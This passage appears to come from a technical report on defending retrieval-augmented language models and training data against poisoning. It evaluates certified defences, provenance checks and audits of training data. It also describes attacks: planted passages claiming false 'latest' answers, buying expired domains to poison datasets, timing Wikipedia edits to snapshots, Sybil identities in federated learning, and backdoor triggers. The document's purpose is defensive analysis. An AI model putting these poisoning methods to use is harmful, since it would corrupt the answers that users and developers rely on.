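With Mistral-7B and the keyword method, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for the usual system. Its certified accuracy was 38 per cent, assuming that one of the ten passages was corrupt. This means that for 38 per cent of the questions, nothing an attacker could write in that passage would remove the right answer from the reply. The test had only 100 questions, so the figure for similar questions could easily be five or ten points higher or lower.

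On the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, the same model's accuracy was 81 per cent without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 71 per cent. Much of the gap between this and the 38 per cent certified on open questions therefore seems to come from the difficulty of combining free text. The attacks the researchers tried on open questions left accuracy at 72 per cent, so the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 38 to 72 per cent. Certified accuracy falls as more passages are corrupt, and reaches zero when five in ten are.

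The procedure starts from clean passages and a known right answer, which a live system doesn't have, so it is a test to run before deployment. For a multiple-choice vote, the operator of a live system can still apply the margin rule to the retrieved passages. If at most one of ten passages is corrupt, a lead of three votes proves that the answer would have been the same without the attack, but not that it is right.

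### A graph of contradictions

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) keep whole documents instead of keywords and try to select only those that haven't been manipulated. Their method also uses the search engine's ranking, since search companies have spent over two decades making it hard for manipulated pages to reach the top.

1. Ask the language model to answer from each document alone.
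2. Compare every pair of answers with a second model, which estimates the probability that two statements contradict each other.
3. Draw a graph in which each document is a point, and a line joins two documents if the probability of contradiction is above one half.
4. Find the largest set of documents with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, choose the one with the best-ranked documents.
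5. Give the documents in that set to the language model together, and return its answer.

Choosing this set is like repairing a contradictory database by deleting as few records as possible. Suppose the first and fourth search results date a treaty to 1848, while the second and third date it to 1850. Both sets have two documents, so the method breaks the tie by choosing 1848, the date in the top result. With 20 documents there are about a million sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

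If the contradiction detector never made a mistake and fewer than half of the documents were malicious, this method would select exactly the honest ones. The honest documents would all be consistent with one another, and any consistent set containing a malicious document would exclude every honest one, so it would be smaller. The proof treats a document as malicious only if its answer contradicts the honest answers, which is reasonable for an attacker who wants to change the answer.

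### Does the theorem apply to ten documents?

Real detectors make mistakes. Let *m* be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the probability that the detector sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between an honest and a malicious answer. Shen and colleagues assume that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and that, for some μ below one half and some δ between 0 and 1,

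ε₁ < μ/*m* and ε₂ < [(1 − μ)*m* − 1] / [(1 + δ)*em*],

where *e* is about 2.718. They prove that the probability of selecting any malicious document then falls exponentially as the number of documents grows, once that number is large enough.

The proof first shows that false contradictions are rare enough to leave a large consistent set of honest documents. It then shows that a malicious document is unlikely to be in a set that large, because the detector would have to miss its contradictions with all the honest documents in the set.

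The condition on false contradictions becomes stricter as documents are added, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of documents. Eight honest documents form 28 pairs, and 80 form 3,160. In the table, μ is as close to one half as possible. The last column gives the proof's upper limit on the probability that false contradictions break up the honest set, only one of the two ways the method can fail.

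| Documents | Honest documents | False contradictions must be below | Upper limit on this kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6.25% | 56% |
| 20 | 16 | 3.1% | 29% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The proof guarantees almost nothing for ten documents, the number used in the main experiments. The limit is useful for 100 documents, but the detector would have to be extremely accurate, and an exact search for the largest set could take far too long.

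The detector must also catch most real contradictions. With eight honest documents and a false contradiction rate just under 6.25 per cent, it can miss at most about 14 per cent of them. If it misses 23 per cent, the false contradiction rate must be below 3.1 per cent.

Shen and colleagues report that their detector is about 91 per cent accurate on standard tests and 70 per cent accurate on deliberately difficult ones. The corresponding error rates of 9 and 30 per cent include mistakes that don't matter to the theorem, so the detector may meet the theorem's conditions even though these rates look too high. In the tests, the detector has to classify whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Confusing "follows" with "neither" counts as an error but adds no line to the graph. Checking the theorem's conditions would require measuring false and missed contradictions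 separately, on the kinds of answers the system actually compares.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the detector's mistakes are independent. If the detector misses each of five contradictions with a probability of 20 per cent, and its mistakes are independent, it misses all five about once in 3,000 times. But honest answers to the same question are often nearly identical, so a planted answer worded to fool the detector when compared with one of them may fool it when compared with the others too. If the mistakes always occur together, the probability of missing all five is still 20 per cent.

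Shen and colleagues also ran simulations with small numbers of documents. With ten documents and 5 per cent false contradictions, the method almost never selected a malicious document until more than about three were malicious. The simulated mistakes were also independent, so this result doesn't show how well the method works when mistakes are correlated.

### How well the graph works in practice

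The experimental results are better than the theorem alone would suggest. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained an injected instruction. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are scores out of 100 assigned by another language model.

| Task | Method | No attack | Top document attacked | Last document attacked |
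|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | All documents together | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA | Contradiction graph | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies | All documents together | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG, keywords | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies | Contradiction graph | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The advantage is clearest for biographies, where the final model benefits from reading full documents.

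For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring highly ranked ones, and apply the graph to the answers from the samples. They report that this version still performed reasonably well when an attacker corrupted the last 40 per cent of the documents. With their default weights, however, the 20 corrupted documents together receive less than 4 per cent of the draws, while the top document receives 10 per cent. The experiment therefore shows the value of a trustworthy ranking, but not that the method tolerates 40 per cent corruption wherever it occurs.

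### A bound on meaning

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) certifies something different. It represents each passage by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the passage's meaning. It forms all 56 possible groups of three from eight retrieved passages, then looks for the group at the centre of the smallest region containing more than half of the groups. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings instead of the original text. If the model accepts only text, another model first turns the average into words.

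The method requires more than half of the groups to be free of poison. One poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so with these settings the guarantee holds for at most one poisoned passage. The "20 per cent" poisoning rate in the main tests is also just one passage in eight, because the researchers rounded down.

The certificate limits how far an attack can rotate the selected group's embedding. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the average limit under the main attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. In another test it was 134 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero. The proof doesn't connect the angle to the wording of the answer, so the certificate doesn't establish that the answer the user reads is stable or valid.

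In their appendix, Tan and colleagues show that their method selects a clean group of passages if clean and poisoned passages are clearly separated. They acknowledge that no method based on geometry can guarantee this if clean and poisoned groups look alike. They say that their guarantee doesn't require a clear separation, which may be true of the limit on the angle but isn't true of the selection of a clean group.

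PRA-RAG does reduce the success of known attacks. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the main attack succeeded 46 per cent of the time without a defence, 9 per cent with RobustRAG and 1 per cent with PRA-RAG. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the success rate was 3 per cent with PRA-RAG and 24 per cent with RobustRAG. But PRA-RAG answered only 37 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for RobustRAG. In the researchers' timings, PRA-RAG took about six seconds per answer and RobustRAG about 26.

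### Attacks designed around the defences

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAGSentinel* that attackers who know a defence can imitate or optimise against checks for consistency between texts. This criticism seems to apply to contradiction graphs. Their method measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model, subtracts the changes that come from the shared topic, and removes the outliers. They prove that it recovers a poison-free set of documents if most documents are honest and the poisoned ones differ enough in their effect on that state. An attacker could try to reduce this difference, but Quan and colleagues report that the method remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked.

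An attacker can also try to get more planted passages retrieved. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a way to optimise fluent text to do this, and its tests include defences that isolate passages. Such an attack can't invalidate a certificate for one corrupted passage in ten, but it can make that budget unrealistic by getting three into the top ten. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) therefore defends the retrieval stage, before the language model reads anything.

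### When honest documents disagree

All these defences favour the majority, but an honest minority may be right. Suppose a company appointed a new chief executive this morning. Of ten retrieved pages, nine name the old chief executive and one names the new one. A vote returns the old name by a wide margin, and the contradiction graph removes the only up-to-date page.

Favoring pages presented as newer would create another weakness. CorruptRAG, one of the attacks in Tan and colleagues' tests, plants a passage stating that the correct answer is outdated and giving a false "latest" one. When only one page reports an update, the text alone may not show whether the update is genuine or an attack.

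A question can also have several right answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a benchmark of 500 such questions. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, while a planted document might give 1998. The questions come with 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and the rest are false or irrelevant. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

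The best of the tested systems scored 34.4 per cent. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. The experiments also show how a majority can mislead. Wang and colleagues kept one document supporting one valid answer and increased the number supporting another from one to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent when a model read all the documents together, even though every document was true. When two valid answers had one document each and the researchers added up to three false documents, accuracy fell by 46 per cent.

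The paper's own method, MADAM-RAG, assigns each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debate for up to three rounds, and another copy summarises the result. This helped the final answer include information supported by only one document, and it produced the best score. But the method has no certificate. The summarising model reads all the replies together, so one corrupted reply could in principle control the answer, as one corrupted passage can in an ordinary system.

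An answer doesn't always need support from a majority of the retrieved passages. If at most two passages are corrupt, at least one honest passage supports any answer that appears in three or more. A system could list every such answer, for example both a professor supported by three passages and a basketball player supported by five. It would still have to omit a valid answer supported by only one or two passages, or mark it as uncertain, because an attacker could have produced the same evidence.

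### What the certificates leave out

The proofs assume that the language model can be trusted. RobustRAG's keyword method has the model turn a list of words into an answer, and its other method uses the model's own knowledge whenever the passages don't clearly agree. If the model has learned a falsehood, the passages may not correct it. A backdoor would be worse, because a trigger in the user's question could corrupt all ten separate answers. Separate certificates against poisoned training data address that risk, but only for much more limited systems. An attacker could also corrupt contradiction detectors and embedding models through their training data.

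The budget also doesn't account for how many passages are useful. Xiang and colleagues divide retrieved passages into useful, irrelevant and malicious ones, and point out that an accurate answer is realistic only if the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones. Suppose that of ten passages, two are useful, three are malicious and five are irrelevant. Only 30 per cent are malicious, but once the irrelevant passages are excluded, the false answer has a majority of three to two.

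This is most likely for obscure questions, like those in the dispute over the Pravda network. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones are useful, honest and not all from the same origin.

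## What does knowing where the data came from add?

Finding out how many of ten retrieved passages share an origin requires provenance, the documented origin and history of a piece of data, because reading the passages does not reveal it. Provenance can support four separate claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record has not changed since somebody calculated the hash | The published hash is genuine |
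| Signature | A named party issued the record | Nobody else has that party's signing key |
| Timestamp | The record existed by a certain date | Whoever assigned the date is honest |
| Training record | A developer trained a particular model on the record | The developer can't forge the training record |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single character changes the code completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. An issuer signs a record by combining the record's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the date.

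Knowing where a record came from doesn't show that it is true. Suppose a clinic mistakenly publishes a maximum dose of 80 mg for a drug whose true limit is 40 mg. The clinic signs the page, a timestamping service dates it, and a developer downloads it unchanged and trains a model on it. The provenance information is correct at all four steps, but the model still learns the wrong dose. Provenance can, however, narrow down who could have corrupted a record and when, which allows a certificate to cover much larger attacks.

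### When the downloaded record differs from the listed one

Some image collections are too large, or too legally awkward, to distribute as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. An image can change between listing and download, and so can the owner of the address, because anyone can buy a domain whose registration has expired.

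In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how many images in web-scale datasets were on expired domains that anyone could buy. In each dataset they examined, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images. Older datasets generally contain more expired domains, but COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to collect, already had 0.1 per cent of its images on expired domains the day it was released. Those domains cost less than $1,000 in total.

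Poisoning such small shares of the data can be enough to cause errors. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of a collection of about 400 million, without changing the captions. The resulting model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60 per cent of trials. They also counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had done so.

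Periodic snapshots create another gap. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies made at set times, and any false edit present when a copy is made stays in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have exploited the predictable schedule to place false edits in 6.5 per cent of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent. Both estimates leave out practical obstacles such as blocked accounts.

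Hashes close the first gap. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image along with the image's address, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. An attacker who buys a listed domain can still delete records but can't alter them. In the vote of five records against two, ruling out alterations raises the certified radius from 1 to 2. Hashes help robustly-reliable learners even more, because deletions can never make one of their certified answers false.

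Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize or re-encode pictures, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless. Perceptual hashes can still match after such changes, but an attacker can design an image to pass a perceptual hash check.

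Changing the snapshot schedule reduces the second gap without closing it. Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 per cent of them against a randomly timed edit, if editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators. According to Carlini and colleagues, this would catch 90 per cent of the bad edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50 per cent after five minutes. Neither change stops an edit that nobody recognises as false.

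Six of the collections now come with image hashes, which the most popular download program can check, but three large collections released after the first version of the study came without any. Hashes also can't protect ordinary web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare against. Graf and colleagues point out that earlier work on poisoned pretraining covered only sources that supply a small part of the data. They therefore studied planted web comments, a few of which survive collection and filtering.

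### A budget measured in time

An attacker who can post web pages or open user accounts can often add as many records as they like, so a limit on the number of corrupted records may not hold for long. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi limit the attacker's time instead. Earliness is the time between the first corrupted record and the end of data collection, and duration is the time between the first corrupted record and the last. Within those limits, the attacker may corrupt any number of records.

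Temporal aggregation suits a system that its operator updates regularly. For example, an operator might train a new model each month on that month's records and have the latest 24 models vote on every answer. If an attack began at most eight months ago, the 16 older models were trained on clean data. If 13 of those vote for X and three for Y, X wins by at least 13 to 11, even if the attacker controls all eight recent models.

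In general, an attack that began at most τ months ago can't change the answer if

V₁ − V₂ > τ,

where V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the leader and any rival among the models more than τ months old. The votes of the recent models don't matter at all.

An attack of up to six months could have happened at any point in the 24 months, so the operator has to check every six-month window. For each window, X must lead by more than six votes among the 18 models trained on the other months. If each model trains on three months of records instead of one, the same attack can affect eight models, which weakens the certificate.

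Wang and Feizi tested the method by having models sort HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54 per cent of the time. With 24 monthly models, accuracy was only slightly lower, and they could certify a sizable share of answers against attacks that began 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted 6 to 9 months. Even if all 24 models agreed, the guarantee could not extend much further, because an attacker active for 13 months would control 13 of them.

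The method requires little extra training because the operator keeps the old models. It works less well when old records go out of date. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for one trained on the latest year. All the monthly models shared one pretrained language model, so the certificate holds only if nobody had poisoned that model.

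The proof requires that attackers can't backdate records. A date displayed on a web page is weak evidence, because the publisher chooses it. The date the collector first saw the content is safer, but it must be recorded for the content itself and not just its address. Storing a hash of the content with the date prevents someone who buys an old domain from replacing a picture while keeping its old date.

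Copying can also prolong an attack. If honest websites keep repeating a false claim after the attacker stops, their copies count towards the attack's duration, because they would not exist without it.

### One source, one vote

Suppose an attacker takes over a website and plants 500 records on it. A system that assigns records to 50 shards by their contents will put about ten of the planted records in each shard, and in the worst case the attacker controls every vote. If the operator instead assigns records by the name of their source, all 500 go to the same shard and can change only one vote.

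The proof for shard voting still applies when whole sources, rather than individual records, are assigned to shards. The formula for the radius is the same, but the result is now a number of corrupt sources. A vote of 34 to 16 therefore withstands eight or nine corrupt sources, depending on who wins ties, however many records each contains. Altering a record also changes no more votes than inserting one, because the new version stays in its source's shard. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends the record-level proof to numerical predictions.

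Knowing where the data came from could greatly reduce the number of models needed. If 250 planted documents all come from one website, three unanimous models are enough, instead of at least 501.

The disadvantage of sharding by source is that sources differ greatly in size. One large website may fill a shard while other shards contain too little to train a useful model, and a fact that only one source reports gets only one informed vote. Copying also weakens the guarantee, because an honest website that repeats a planted claim carries it into another shard.

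Knowing which records came from the same source can also make learning possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. If an adversary controls a fixed fraction of a single corpus, some error is unavoidable however large the corpus is. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best rule if the records come in separate batches from several sources, the adversary controls fewer than half of the sources, and each source supplies enough records. It also proves that merging the sources before using a robust training method can't give this guarantee.

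Most published certificates that count sources come from federated learning, a form of distributed training in which participants don't share their records. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains many models on random groups of participants and certifies the models' vote against a limited number of malicious participants, who may change all their data and everything they send. *FLCert* (2022) adds a version with fixed groups, the closest match to source-level sharding. This version assigns each participant to one group by a hash of their user ID, trains one model per group and takes a majority vote. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) also keeps sources separate but combines their gradients with robust averaging instead of a vote.

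### Cheap false identities

*FLCert* uses IDs that participants can't change after registration, so nobody can move to another group. But one person may be able to register many times. If an internet domain costs $10 a year, an attacker can buy ten for $100, choose names that fall into different shards, and use these ten corrupt sources to overturn the vote of 34 to 16. For $2,500, the attacker can buy 250 domains and again spread 250 documents over 250 shards.

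Sybils are false identities controlled by one person. In an experiment in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), ten honest participants trained a model to read handwritten digits, with their updates combined by plain averaging. One malicious participant succeeded 35.9 per cent of the time, and two succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time. The paper's defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose updates are suspiciously similar.

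*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this defence on a model trained by hospitals. FoolsGold gave the Sybils no weight even when they made up 60 per cent of participants, while three other defences failed once the share reached half. When independent random noise was added to each Sybil's updates, the Sybils resembled one another less than the honest hospitals did, so FoolsGold reduced the weight of the honest hospitals instead.

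The paper's remedy is to check identities before anyone can join. That limits how many identities an attacker can obtain, but it doesn't stop a genuine hospital from sending corrupt updates. Web crawls have no entry check. An operator could group websites by owner rather than by domain where the owner is known, and set the budget by how many separate identities an attacker could afford.

### Proving what a model was trained on

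A certificate is valid only if the operator trained the models as described. A customer who receives a certificate based on 50 separate shards usually has to take the operator's word that the shards were separate. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies how a developer could prove which data produced a model, a procedure it calls a proof of training data.

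The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor has to rule out two kinds of deception: checkpoints that don't come from the declared training run, and a false dataset constructed to lead to the same final model. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so Choi and colleagues combine cheaper checks:

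1. The developer hashes every record, combines the hashes with a small random number, and hashes the result to obtain the random seed. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the records. Changing one character in one record would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't design false records to steer training towards a chosen result.
2. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint fits the records that supposedly came just before it. Models fit records better immediately after training on them, so the auditor compares the loss on a sample of those records with the loss on records kept out of training.
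3. The auditor looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and repeats the training for suspicious segments.

The new checks require about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training if the auditor samples 1 per cent of the records. Repeating segments takes additional computation. In experiments with a small language model, the checks detected both a transcript that joined two different training runs and fabricated checkpoints that lay between two real ones. They could also flag a segment in which the developer had skipped just 5 per cent of the declared records.

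Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because an auditor who has never seen the added records can't test whether the model has memorised them. When Choi and colleagues added data from the code-sharing site GitHub amounting to 5 per cent of a segment, repeating that segment exposed the addition. But they say the method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. Their main experiment had 18 segments. If a developer hid 250 poisoned documents in one of them, an auditor who repeated one segment at random would have a 1 in 18 chance of choosing the right one, and even then the effect might be too small to distinguish from hardware noise.

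This gap is serious for certificates based on votes, because a developer could secretly add the same small set of records to every shard. That would invalidate the proof, and the checks might find nothing. An honest developer with a poisoned corpus would also pass, because the transcript would accurately include the poison. Anyone who later discovered the poison could still use the transcript to find out which models had trained on it.

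Choi and colleagues present their checks as an opening proposal without a proof of security. The method needs the data in advance, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, an important part of how developers train current assistants. The auditor also needs access to confidential data and similar hardware.

### What current practice checks

Many developers reuse datasets without clear records of their origin. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models, tracing each dataset's sources, licences and descent from earlier datasets. An operator could use these findings to avoid treating two datasets with a common ancestor as independent. The audit describes whole datasets, though, so it can't show whether a particular record is genuine or true.

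Content credentials are signed records, attached to a media file, of who made it, how, and what edits followed. In model signing, a developer signs a finished model so that users can confirm that the file came from that developer and hasn't changed since. The signature is valid even if the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

The fullest official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations sign their original data and every revision, record changes in a ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite, and abandon a training run if the database fails its certificate check. It also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal statement that datasets and models are free from known compromised data, though such a statement doesn't cover poison that nobody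 has discovered. The agencies acknowledge that credentials don't establish truth and that filtering out malicious data is a "best-effort endeavor".

Some of the advice is weaker than the certificates discussed here. For web crawls, the agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This is a vote among websites, which an attacker can win by buying domains or getting others to copy the pair. The agencies also propose adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that extra clean data gives little protection against a planted backdoor.

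The European Union has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Providers must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before placing a model on the EU market. The form begins with the provider, the model, the kinds of data and the overall size of the corpus. A summary can help outsiders decide what to ask a developer, but it can't show whether a particular record was in the corpus or whether the developer left something out. Checking that would require something like the transcript that Choi and colleagues propose, which a developer is unlikely to publish because it contains the training data and the model.
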